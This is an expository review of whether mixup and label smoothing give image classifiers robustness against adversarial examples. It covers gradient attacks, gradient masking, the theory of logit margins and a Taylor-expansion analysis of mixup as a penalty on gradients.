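# Mixup and label smoothing as defences against adversarial examples, compared with random data augmentation

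## Adversarial examples and what each training method changes

Mixup and label smoothing are small changes to how people train neural networks to classify images. Mixup replaces the training images with weighted averages of pairs of images, and averages their labels with the same weights. Label smoothing changes only the labels, moving a little of the probability in each from the correct class to the others. Engineers use both mainly because they reduce ordinary mistakes on new images. Both also have a reputation as a defence that takes almost no extra effort against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Published results disagree on whether that reputation is deserved, partly because researchers tested their networks with attacks of different strengths.

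### Small changes and the decision boundary

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a hardly perceptible change to an image can make a deep network misclassify it. The researchers found such changes by searching for those that most increased the network's error. The same change could also make a network trained on a different subset of the dataset misclassify the image, so the vulnerability was not specific to a single training run.

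Much of the later research uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Suppose a network classifies one of these images, x, correctly. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if the network puts it in a different class and the perturbation δ is no larger than an agreed limit, ε. Researchers measure the size of δ either by the largest change to any single number (the ℓ∞ norm) or by its Euclidean length (the ℓ2 norm). The usual ℓ∞ limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. If all 3,072 values change by that much, δ has a Euclidean length of about 1.7, whereas a common ℓ2 limit is about 0.5, so a robustness figure can't be interpreted without its norm and ε.

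Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, strictly, is the share that it still classifies correctly under every perturbation within the limit. In practice, researchers report accuracy under one stated attack.

A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, called a logit and written zₖ for class k. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the network's answer is the class with the highest logit. Where the logits for cat and dog are equal, and higher than the rest, lies the decision boundary between cat and dog. To turn a cat into a dog, an attacker has to bring the logit margin, the cat score minus the dog score, below zero. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, worked out roughly how large a perturbation that takes. If the logits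 change linearly near the image, the required ℓ∞ perturbation is

ε ≈ m / ‖∇ₓm‖₁,

where m is the margin and the denominator adds up how fast m changes with each of the image's numbers. A wide margin is no protection if the margin also collapses quickly. Multiplying every logit by ten multiplies both parts of the fraction by ten and leaves the boundary exactly where it was.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why such tiny changes are enough. If a score is a weighted sum of the inputs, an attacker can move every input by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. This shifts the score by ε times the number of inputs times the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96 times the average weight size, though no colour value moves by more than about 3% of its range.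 If the attacker picks each direction at random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and with weights of similar size the typical shift is only about 1.7 times the average weight size. Deep networks are not linear, and theorists are still studying why small changes fool them so easily, recently in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

### Attacks, from weak to strong

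The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, applies the same recipe to a whole network. Goodfellow and colleagues computed the gradient of the training loss L with respect to the image, and moved every number by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y)).

The attack takes a single step. At ε = 0.25, it gave one network an error rate of 89.4% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

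Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

δ⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = P( δ⁽ⁱ⁾ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x + δ⁽ⁱ⁾), y)) ).

Here η is the step size, and P returns the perturbation to the allowed range whenever a step leaves it. Under an ℓ∞ limit, P clips each entry of δ to between −ε and ε. The search starts from zero or from a random point in the range. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued that PGD is about as strong as an attack can be if it relies on gradients alone. They also published a CIFAR-10 network, trained to resist attack, whose accuracy depended substantially on the choice of attack. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, but at ε = 8/255 its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

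Undefended networks are fooled much faster. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 (a widely used design) trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. At ε = 4/255, fooling the network took three PGD steps for the median image. They also point out that checking every perturbation within the range is computationally infeasible, so an attack's failure on an image does not prove that the image is safe. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack gives a loose bound.

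AutoAttack tightens the upper bound on robust accuracy by combining attacks that fail in different cases. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, used four attacks and counted an image as lost if any of them succeeded. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximises the usual cross-entropy loss, and the other maximises a ratio of logit differences that does not change when all the logits are rescaled. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary. Square Attack uses no gradients and searches with random changes, up to 5,000 queries per image. Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of them, by more than ten points for 13. A model from Mądry and colleagues dropped only three points, from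 a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

A thirty-point drop in accuracy under a stronger attack is usually a sign of gradient masking, in which the network's gradients misdirect or stall the weaker attack although adversarial examples still exist. Croce and Hein show that when a network gives one class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow. One CIFAR-10 model kept 79.67% accuracy against their cross-entropy version of PGD but only 40.22% against the full AutoAttack. Dividing that model's logits by a constant made plain PGD far more effective without changing any of the model's decisions.

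Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one major conference and found that seven relied on masking. They broke six of those completely and the seventh in part. They also describe warning signs that are useful for judging any robustness claim. Something is wrong if one-step attacks beat many-step attacks, or if an attacker without access to the network's weights (a black-box attacker) does better than one with full access (a white-box attacker). It is also suspicious if an attack with no size limit fails on some images, or if random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient methods missed.

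Defences against adversarial examples have usually been poorly tested. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that other researchers soon refute most papers that propose a defence. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues altered each defended network slightly so that every test image was certain to have an adversarial example, then reran the attack from the defence's original evaluation. For 11 of 13 published defences, the attack failed to find these examples.

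Label smoothing keeps a network from becoming almost certain, so it should not cause the rounding problem, but it can affect attacks in other ways. In the toy example of *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020), smoothing narrows the range of the logits and shifts the point where two scores cross. An attack that only lowers the correct class's score then finds no adversarial example within the allowed range of perturbations.

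### Adversarial training

The defence against which researchers judge all others is adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ].

The inner part is an attack that searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. Each round perturbs a batch of training images by running PGD against the current network, then updates the weights using the perturbed images and their true labels. Athalye and colleagues found no sign that this defence depends on gradient masking.

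Adversarial training is slow. With seven PGD steps per batch, each update needs seven extra forward and backward passes through the network. Shafahi and colleagues estimated that training against strong attacks takes 10 to 100 times as long as standard training.

### Random augmentation, label smoothing and mixup

Random augmentation changes an image without changing its class, for example by flipping it, cropping it, shifting its colours or adding a little noise. The training pair (x, y) becomes (T(x), y), where T is the random change. The standard choice for CIFAR-10 adds a 4-pixel border to each side of the image and cuts a random 32 by 32 square out of the result. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) use this as their baseline in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*.

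Adversarial training also changes the input and keeps the label, but it protected much better than random noise of the same size when Goodfellow and colleagues compared them on MNIST. Against FGSM, the untreated network had an error of 89.4%, and networks trained with one of two kinds of random noise had errors of 86.2% and 90.4%. Adversarial training reduced the error to 17.9%. Random changes mostly cancel, as in the weighted sum above, so training with them rarely produces a hard example.

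Christian Szegedy, who had co-written the 2013 paper on adversarial examples, introduced label smoothing with another group in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015). A normal label is "one-hot": 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Smoothing replaces it with

(1 − s)y + s/K,

where K is the number of classes and s the smoothing factor. With a one-hot label the loss keeps falling as the correct logit pulls further ahead of the others, without end, and the group thought this made networks overconfident and prone to overfitting. A smoothed label penalises a runaway lead. With s = 0.1 on ImageNet it lowered the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points. They did not present it as a defence.

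Mixup comes from Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*. It takes two training examples at random, usually of different classes, and trains on

λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ with label λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂.

Mixup draws a new mixing weight λ each time from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1, the original mixup paper's setting for CIFAR-10, every λ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A small α puts most draws near 0 or 1, so a typical blend is one picture with a faint trace of another, and as α approaches zero mixup becomes ordinary training. On ImageNet, the paper found that α values from 0.1 to 0.4 helped and that large ones made the network underfit. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes many methods that build on mixup, including CutMix, which pastes a rectangle of one image into another, and Manifold Mixup, which blends the network's internal features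 instead of pixels.

In a ten-class dataset, mixup might blend a cat photograph with a dog photograph using λ = 0.7. Where a colour value is 200 in the cat image and 100 in the dog image, the mixed value is 170, and the label becomes 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. Label smoothing with s = 0.1 leaves the cat photograph unchanged but sets its label to 0.9 + 0.1/10 = 0.91 for cat and 0.01 for every other class. Random augmentation might crop the photograph, which moves the cat a few pixels and leaves the label at 1 for cat.

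| Method | Input | Cat | Dog | Each other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | cat image | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixup, λ = 0.7 | 70% cat image, 30% dog image | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Label smoothing, s = 0.1 | cat image | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Random augmentation | cropped cat image | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Mixup changes both the input and the label, label smoothing changes only the label, and random augmentation changes only the input. Label smoothing gives all incorrect classes the same probability whatever the picture looks like, so dog and truck might each get 0.01. Mixup gives probability only to the classes in the blended image, in proportion to each one's share of the blend.

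Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of mixup separately on clean CIFAR-10 images to see whether the combination matters. With the better of two regularisation settings for each method, test error was 5.18% for plain training, 5.02% for label smoothing, 5.04% for added noise, and 4.98% for blended images with the smoothed label of the nearer original. Full mixup reached 4.24%. Most of the improvement in clean accuracy therefore came from tying the label to the blend, but the comparison included no attacks. Mixup can also be combined with random data augmentation. The ImageNet networks in the same paper all trained on random crops and flips, with or without mixup.

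### Why people hoped for robustness, and how to check

Mixup and label smoothing were attractive because they need no attack during training, which saves computation. Label smoothing also seemed promising because it directly shrinks logit margins, which Shafahi and colleagues noticed adversarial training does too. They credit Warde-Farley and Goodfellow (2016) with first observing that smoothing helps against attacks. In *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019), a network trained with label smoothing alone was nearly as robust as adversarially trained ones under ten steps of PGD. For mixup, Zhang and colleagues argued that training on blended images keeps the loss from changing sharply along the lines between training images, and their first tests showed gains against one-step attacks.

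Mathematical analysis can explain why changing labels or blending inputs should move the decision boundary or flatten the loss, but its results hold for simplified models or very small perturbations, and a real network may not meet the assumptions. Attacks on networks trained with mixup or label smoothing alone test directly whether these methods provide robustness. A successful attack shows that the network is not robust at the ε tested, but high accuracy under attack is good evidence of robustness only if the attack was strong.

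To test whether mixup is a better defence than random augmentation, researchers have to hold the network, the training schedule and the attack fixed and change only the augmentation. Showing that mixup beats plain training isn't enough, because random augmentation might do just as well. Other experiments add mixup or softened labels to adversarial training. They test the more modest claim that these methods can improve a defence that already works, for instance by limiting robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on the test data late in training while it still rises on the training data. A gain in these experiments is not evidence that either method could replace adversarial training.

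## The theory of label smoothing and the gap between class scores

Label smoothing affects a network only through the training loss, so a little algebra is enough to show what it does to the logits. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* gives the derivation. Let t be the correct class and let Mᵢ = zₜ − zᵢ be its logit margin over another class i. With a one-hot label, the cross-entropy loss is

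L = ln(1 + Σ e^(−Mᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the incorrect classes. Widening any margin lowers this loss, however wide the margin already is. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that the best logits are therefore not finite numbers, provided the network is flexible enough to give each training image any logits at all.

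Smoothing the label adds a second term:

L = ln(1 + Σ e^(−Mᵢ)) + (s/K) Σ Mᵢ.

The new term rises in proportion to the margins, so it pushes them down while the first term pushes them up. The derivative shows where the two balance:

∂L/∂Mᵢ = s/K − pᵢ.

Here pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to incorrect class i. Widening the margin over class i lowers the loss while pᵢ is above s/K and raises it once pᵢ is below. At the minimum every incorrect class has a probability of exactly s/K, which makes all the margins equal. Solving for their common value m gives

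m = ln((K(1 − s) + s) / s).

The value m is the logarithm of the ratio between the smoothed label's values for the two classes. For the cat photograph with s = 0.1, the label has 0.91 for cat and 0.01 for dog, so m is ln(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5. With s = 0.9, the values are 0.19 and 0.09, and m is about 0.75. The same rule holds for any soft label without zeros. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) derives it for a network that learns to match another network's probabilities.

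The formula agrees well with the logits that *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* reports for networks trained with different smoothing factors.

| Smoothing factor s | Predicted margin m (K = 10) | Measured range of the logits | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no finite value | −5.00 to 15 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 4.51 | −0.55 to 4.5 | 5.05 |
| 0.3 | 3.19 | −0.40 to 3.0 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 2.40 | −0.30 to 2.2 | 2.50 |
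| 0.7 | 1.67 | −0.20 to 1.6 | 1.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.08 to 0.7 | 0.78 |

The measured widths are slightly larger than m, as expected if the network's outputs for some images miss the target slightly. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* provides a separate check. The network it examines most closely was trained on labels of 0.25 for the correct class and about 0.083 for each of the others, so the predicted margin is ln 3, or about 1.1. The logits spanned about 1.2, compared with about 20 without smoothing.

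### The case for robustness

It isn't obvious why narrower margins should make a network harder to fool. Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, made the fullest theoretical case that they do. They start from a general soft label,

(1 − s)y + s·q′,

where q′ can be any set of probabilities over the classes. Training on this label is equivalent to training with the ordinary loss plus a penalty. The penalty is s times the difference between the correct logit and the average of all the logits, weighted by q′. If q′ spreads its probability evenly over all K classes, the penalty is the term (s/K) Σ Mᵢ from above.

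Their main proposal, adversarial label smoothing, picks the q′ that makes the loss as large as possible, which puts all of the moved probability on the class with the lowest logit. If truck has the lowest logit for a cat photograph, s = 0.1 gives a label of 0.9 cat and 0.1 truck. The label can change during training, because updating the weights can change which class has the lowest logit. Goibert and Dohmatob describe the method as the label counterpart of adversarial training. It takes almost no extra time, since the network computes the logits anyway.

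One variant gives the probability to the strongest incorrect class, which penalises the margin an attacker has to close. Another uses a temperature setting to move gradually between the adversarial label and the standard one.

In their first argument for robustness, Goibert and Dohmatob observed smaller gradients after smoothing and concluded that attacks would need larger perturbations. The perturbation an attack needs is roughly the margin divided by the margin's gradient, which is the difference between the two logits' gradients. But their printed formula has 1 where the margin should be, so any reduction in the gradients looks like a gain. In the version by Shafahi and colleagues, whose reasoning they follow, the numerator is the margin, which smoothing also shrinks.

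The second argument is about the boundary itself. Because smoothing penalises very confident answers, Goibert and Dohmatob expect training to place the boundary in a sparsely populated region between the classes, where few examples are close enough to attack. They illustrate this with a two-class problem in which each feature j is normally distributed, with mean μⱼ in one class and −μⱼ in the other, and variance σⱼ² in both. The linear classifier that best withstands an ℓ∞ attack of size ε has weights proportional to

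sign(μⱼ) · max(|μⱼ| − ε, 0) / σⱼ².

The robust classifier gives no weight to a feature whose mean is smaller than ε, because the attacker can push that feature's average past zero. The classifier with the best clean accuracy weights each feature by μⱼ/σⱼ². In the experiment every mean equals its variance, so the best clean classifier weights all features equally. At ε = 0.2, the robust classifier would give a weight of 0.8 to a feature with mean 1, 0.2 to one with mean 0.25, and nothing to one with mean 0.1. Adversarial label smoothing produced weights that also favoured features with larger means. These classifiers did better under attack than the best clean classifier and had nearly the same clean accuracy.

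A later theorem weakens this example. In *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) studied linear classifiers trained with penalties on the logits, including label smoothing. They proved that on normally distributed data, any convex loss with a single minimum leads to the weights of Fisher's linear discriminant. When the features are independent, those weights are μⱼ/σⱼ², the same as for the best clean classifier. In this two-class problem, standard smoothing and the adversarial variant with s below 0.5 both have convex losses, so the theorem covers them, and neither would favour the robust features given unlimited data. The gain that Goibert and Dohmatob saw probably came from the limited training sample or from stopping training before the loss reached its minimum.

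### Small logits are not enough

The gradient argument also has to account for the margin. Dividing all of a network's logits by ten shrinks the margins and gradients by the same factor but leaves the decision boundary in place, so every adversarial example for the original network also fools the rescaled one. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced the FAB attack, states this invariance and proves that FAB returns the same result at any scale. Small logits or gradients alone therefore do not show that a network is robust. Smoothing makes a network more robust only if it shrinks the gradient difference by a larger factor than the margin.

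That condition is demanding when s = 0.9. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and the logits change linearly near the image, a network with a margin of 4.5 can withstand ε = 8/255 only if the absolute values of the gradient difference, summed over all 3,072 numbers in the image, total at most about 143. With a margin of 0.75, the limit is about 24.

The ratio of margin to gradient difference is a reasonable guide when perturbations are small. Shafahi and colleagues checked it on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, where it predicted that 55.0% of images would survive FGSM, and 56.2% did. It was much less accurate for an adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3, where it predicted that 56.7% would survive, and 95.3% did.

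They used the ratio to compare training methods on MNIST. Adversarial training shrank the margins but shrank the gradient differences far more, so the ratio rose. Label smoothing alone also reduced both, but the margins shrank enough to cancel the benefit, and robustness fell very slightly. With label smoothing, the ratio rose sharply only when they also added random Gaussian noise to the training images. The two logits' gradients then became smaller and pointed in more similar directions, which makes it hard to lower the correct class's score without also lowering the other. They explain that smoothing controls the logits only at the training images, and noise extends that control to the space around them. This supports combining smoothing with random augmentation and counts against using smoothing alone as a defence.

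Kanai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They argue that logits must be finite for there to be a limit on how fast they can change, but that finite logits don't guarantee such a limit. To test this, they forced the logits to be small by passing them through tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The numbers going into the tanh could still grow without limit, and when they were large, the networks remained vulnerable to 100 steps of PGD at ε = 4/255. Among networks trained with smoothing or a direct penalty on the logits, those with smaller logits survived this attack more often. This is weak evidence that small logits make networks more robust, because small logits can also make PGD less effective.

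Smoothing can do more than rescale a network. In linear models, when a flat boundary can separate the training data, ordinary cross-entropy tends towards the solution of a support vector machine, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Beck and colleagues show that a logit penalty leads training away from this solution, towards a boundary that packs the logits tightly around the target m. This boundary can classify new examples better, but it is no longer guaranteed to have the greatest possible Euclidean distance to the nearest training example. Goibert and Dohmatob compare the effect of smoothing to that of a support vector machine, but in linear models ordinary cross-entropy is the closer match.

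In simulations by Beck and colleagues, the direction of the weights jumped as soon as any penalty was present, then changed little as the penalty grew. The length of the weights, which sets the scale of the logits, kept changing. If deep networks behave similarly, going from light to heavy smoothing should mostly rescale the logits, and a large rise in accuracy under attack would need another explanation. They confirmed part of the pattern on features from a ResNet-18, but they trained only the last layer and did not run adversarial attacks.

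### How flat scores can mislead an attack

Although rescaling leaves the adversarial examples in place, it can change whether PGD finds them. PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with the true one-hot label, which Croce and Hein write as

∇L = −(1 − pₜ)∇zₜ + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ,

with the sum again over the incorrect classes. The attack pushes the correct logit down and every other logit up, in proportion to its probability. Suppose an unsmoothed network gives the cat photograph 0.9 for cat, 0.09 for dog and 0.01 for the other eight classes together. Nearly all of the upward push then goes to dog, the easiest target. In a network that has reached its smoothing target at s = 0.9, all nine incorrect classes have 0.09, so the attack spreads its effort evenly among them. Small logits also keep it from focusing later. Once the dog logit is 0.75 above the truck logit, dog still gets only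 about twice the weight of truck. At a lead of 4.5, it would get 90 times the weight.

Multiplying the logits by a constant before computing the loss sharpens these weights without changing any decision. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) examined a published CIFAR-10 defence whose logits were close to zero and had little spread. Its accuracy under PGD with a cross-entropy loss fell from 52.34% to 18.29% when they rescaled the logits inside the attack. They attribute the weakness of the original attack to the loss changing too little between steps. Very large logits can also stall PGD because the gradient then rounds to zero, so the attack works best at a scale in between.

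The gradient can also point the wrong way. In the toy example from *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, the input is a single number x, and the curves of the correct logit and a rival logit cross at points that smoothing moves farther apart. An attack that lowers the correct logit moves left from x and reaches the limit, x − ε, before it finds a crossing. Smoothing does protect the input on that side, but if there is a crossing within ε on the right, the input is still vulnerable and the attack has missed it. Compressing both curves by the same factor would not move the crossings, so the example depends on smoothing changing the curves unequally. The paper does not explain why that should happen in a real network.

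Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) give a clearer case of misdirection in *Imbalanced Gradients*, using a toy example. The input starts at 0, and the attacker may move it anywhere between −2 and +2. Moving right lowers the correct logit quickly and the rival logit slowly, so the margin narrows at first and the attack continues to +2, where the correct class is still ahead. Moving left would have raised the rival logit until it overtook the correct one. An attack that only tried to raise the rival logit would have found this adversarial example, but the usual margin loss follows whichever logit has the steeper slope. Ma and colleagues name label smoothing as one of the main causes of such imbalances in slope, though their toy example does not show how smoothing produces them.

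In networks with thousands of inputs, a distorted loss can also trap PGD at many local peaks. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found such peaks after logit squeezing, a method closely related to label smoothing that penalises the squared size of the logits directly. Their MNIST network, trained with both logit squeezing and random noise, kept 70.6% accuracy against a standard 40-step PGD attack. When PGD instead took 200 larger steps from each of 10,000 random starting points, accuracy fell to 5.0%. The stronger attack reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy only from 95.2% to 88.0%.

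## The theory of mixup as a penalty on gradients, and its effect on the boundary

Label smoothing acts on the logits only at the training images. Mixup also trains the network on points between those images, so it can influence how fast the logits change as an image changes. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, expressed this influence as a set of penalties on the network's derivatives, and used them to prove a link between mixup and adversarial training. (Linjun Zhang, the first author, is not the Zhang who introduced mixup.)

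### Mixup as training on moved images

The robustness analysis covers two classes, with labels 0 and 1. The network gives a single score f(x), the logit margin of class 1 over class 0, so a positive score means class 1. The probability of class 1 is p = 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))), and the cross-entropy loss is

L(f(x), y) = ln(1 + e^(f(x))) − y·f(x).

The label y appears only in the last product, so the loss for a blended label is a weighted average of the losses for the two original labels. If a blend is 70% cat and 30% dog, its loss is 0.7 times the loss with the label "cat" plus 0.3 times the loss with the label "dog". Over all pairs of images, mixup therefore has exactly the same average loss as training on moved images with unblended labels:

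L_mix = average of L( f(x + (1 − λ)(r − x)), y ).

Each training image x keeps its own label y but moves a fraction 1 − λ of the way towards r, another training image picked at random. The weight λ now follows a Beta(α + 1, α) distribution instead of Beta(α, α), because a blend counts towards each of its two images in proportion to that image's share. This makes high values of λ more likely. Writing E for an average, the average fraction moved is

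E[1 − λ] = α / (2α + 1),

which is 1/3 for α = 1 and 1/7 for α = 0.2.

### The three penalties

When the move is small, the slope and curvature of f at x are enough to estimate the loss at the moved image. Zhang, Deng and colleagues used a second-order Taylor expansion for this, and obtained the ordinary loss plus three terms. For one image, the terms are

R₁ = E[1 − λ] · (p − y) · ∇f(x)·(r̄ − x)

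R₂ = ½ E[(1 − λ)²] · p(1 − p) · average over r of (∇f(x)·(r − x))²

R₃ = ½ E[(1 − λ)²] · (p − y) · average over r of (r − x)ᵀ ∇²f(x) (r − x).

Here r̄ is the average training image, and ∇²f(x) is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. The factor E[(1 − λ)²] is half of E[1 − λ], so it is 1/6 for α = 1.

R₁ depends on how the score changes as the image fades towards the average image. The factor p − y is the prediction error, which is negative for class 1 and positive for class 0. R₁ is positive if fading moves the score towards the wrong class, so training reduces that slope, mainly for images the network doesn't yet classify confidently.

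R₂ penalises steep slopes in the directions of other training images, whether the score rises or falls. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p = 0.99, so this penalty also weakens as the network becomes confident. R₃ depends on the score's curvature in the same directions. It raises the loss if the score bends towards the wrong class and lowers it if the score bends the other way.

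All three terms measure change only in directions in which training images differ. A gradient component perpendicular to all of those directions, however large, adds nothing to R₁ or R₂, but an attacker can still exploit it. Real photographs vary at least slightly in every direction, but much less in some than in others, and the penalty is weakest where they vary least. Random noise, by contrast, can penalise slopes in all directions equally.

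### The theorem for logistic regression

Logistic regression is the case f(x) = θ·x, where θ is a list of weights, one per input. An attacker who may move the image by a Euclidean distance η does best by moving it along θ or directly against it, which changes the score by η‖θ‖₂. Expanded to second order, the loss under this attack is

L + η·|p − y|·‖θ‖₂ + ½η²·p(1 − p)·‖θ‖₂².

The two extra terms resemble R₁ and R₂. Zhang, Deng and colleagues proved that, for any θ that classifies every training image correctly, the approximate mixup loss is at least as large as the approximate adversarial loss for an ℓ2 attack of radius ε_mix√d, where

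ε_mix = R · c_x · E[1 − λ].

Each image has d input values (3,072 for CIFAR-10). Every training image has a Euclidean length of at least c_x√d, where c_x is a constant. R is the smallest value of |cos(θ, x)| over the training images x, where cos(θ, x) is the cosine of the angle between θ and x. Since an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε has a Euclidean length of at most ε√d, the theorem also covers ℓ∞ attacks of size ε_mix.

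The proof compares the terms one by one. R₃ is zero because a linear score has no curvature. If the average training image is zero, R₁ becomes E[1 − λ]·|p − y|·|θ·x|. Since |θ·x| equals ‖θ‖₂·‖x‖₂·|cos(θ, x)|, which is at least ‖θ‖₂·c_x√d·R, R₁ is at least as large as the first extra term in the adversarial loss. The same bound shows that R₂ is at least as large as the second extra term.

The size of the protected range depends heavily on R. With c_x = 0.5 as an illustration and d = 3,072, the formula gives these values:

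| Mixup parameter α | E[1 − λ] | R | ε_mix | ℓ2 radius ε_mix√d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.1 | 4.25/255 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.01 | 0.425/255 | 0.092 |
| 0.2 | 1/7 | 0.1 | 1.82/255 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 1/7 | 0.01 | 0.182/255 | 0.040 |

Reaching the usual limit of 8/255 with α = 1 would take an R of about 0.19. Even these figures assume too large a c_x. Colour values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so after subtracting the average image, c_x could not be much above 0.2. Setting c_x to 0.2, with α = 1 and R = 0.1, gives only 1.7/255.

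### What R measures

In a linear classifier of this kind, the distance from an image to the decision boundary is ‖x‖₂·|cos(θ, x)|. R is therefore the smallest ratio, over the training images, of this distance to the image's length ‖x‖₂. A large gradient component that doesn't help tell the images apart makes R small. For example, if that component is perpendicular to every image and ten times as long as the rest of the gradient, R cannot exceed 0.1.

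On this reading, the theorem's guarantee is also weak. For each training image, the protected radius is at most E[1 − λ] times the image's distance from the boundary, which is a third of that distance when α = 1 and at most half for any α. An attack within that radius could not make the linear classifier misclassify any training image, whether or not it was trained with mixup. The theorem limits how much the loss can rise within the radius, but it does not show that mixup moves the boundary further away.

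For logistic regression, the same bound holds without the Taylor expansion. The loss is convex in the score, so an image's average loss over its blends is at least the loss at its average blend. If the training images average to zero, the average blend is the original image shrunk by the fraction E[1 − λ]. This shrunken image has the same score as the original after an attack that moves it that fraction of the distance to the boundary. The bound is therefore limited for linear models by its small radius, not by the approximation.

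Zhang, Deng and colleagues expected R to grow during training, because larger scores keep lowering the loss on correctly classified images, and

|f(x)| = ‖∇f(x)‖₂ · ‖x‖₂ · |cos(∇f(x), x)|.

A larger cosine would increase the score, but so would a longer gradient, which can come from rescaling the logits. Whether R grows therefore has to be tested experimentally. They used 100 random points in ten dimensions and a network with two hidden layers of 50 units each. R rose from 0.0000227 before training to 0.0611 after, and the cosine exceeded 0.8 for several points. An R of 0.0611 would give an ε_mix of 2.6/255 with α = 1 and c_x = 0.5. But the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.3 in ten dimensions, compared with about 0.02 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, so R could be much smaller for an image classifier.

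They also proved a version for logistic regression in which a constant replaces R, so the radius need not shrink as the training set grows. This version requires the best classifiers to point in sufficiently similar directions, and a fixed share of images to have a cosine above some threshold with all of those classifiers.

### From linear models to networks

Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions of the input space, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. If it also has no bias terms, which are constants added to a unit's input, then f(x) = ∇f(x)·x. Zhang, Deng and colleagues used these two facts to extend the theorem to ReLU networks, with ∇f(x) in place of θ. The extended theorem has the same form and formula for ε_mix, but R is now the smallest |cos(∇f(x),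 x)| over the training images.

The Taylor approximation is a more serious limitation. An expansion around x describes only the linear region that contains x, whereas mixup moves images a long way. With a standard deviation of 0.2 per colour value, two random CIFAR-10 images are about 16 apart in Euclidean distance, so the average move with α = 1 is about 5. The largest perturbation at ε = 8/255 is only 1.7 long. A move of 5 can take an image through many linear regions and across the decision boundary.

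Even within one region, the second-order estimate can be badly wrong when logits are large. Suppose an image of class 1 has a score of 10, and blending it with an image of class 0 lowers the score along a straight line to −2. The loss for the label 1 is then 2.13, but the second-order estimate is about 0.004. Zhang, Deng and colleagues found that the expansion closely matched the actual mixup loss for logistic regression and a two-layer network, but they tested it on "two moons", a toy set of points in the plane. *Noisy Feature Mixup* (Lim, Erichson and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory to blends with added random noise, and makes the need for small moves explicit by multiplying 1 − λ by a small number. It also states the condition that the training data average to zero, which Zhang, Deng and colleagues use in their proofs but leave out of their theorem.

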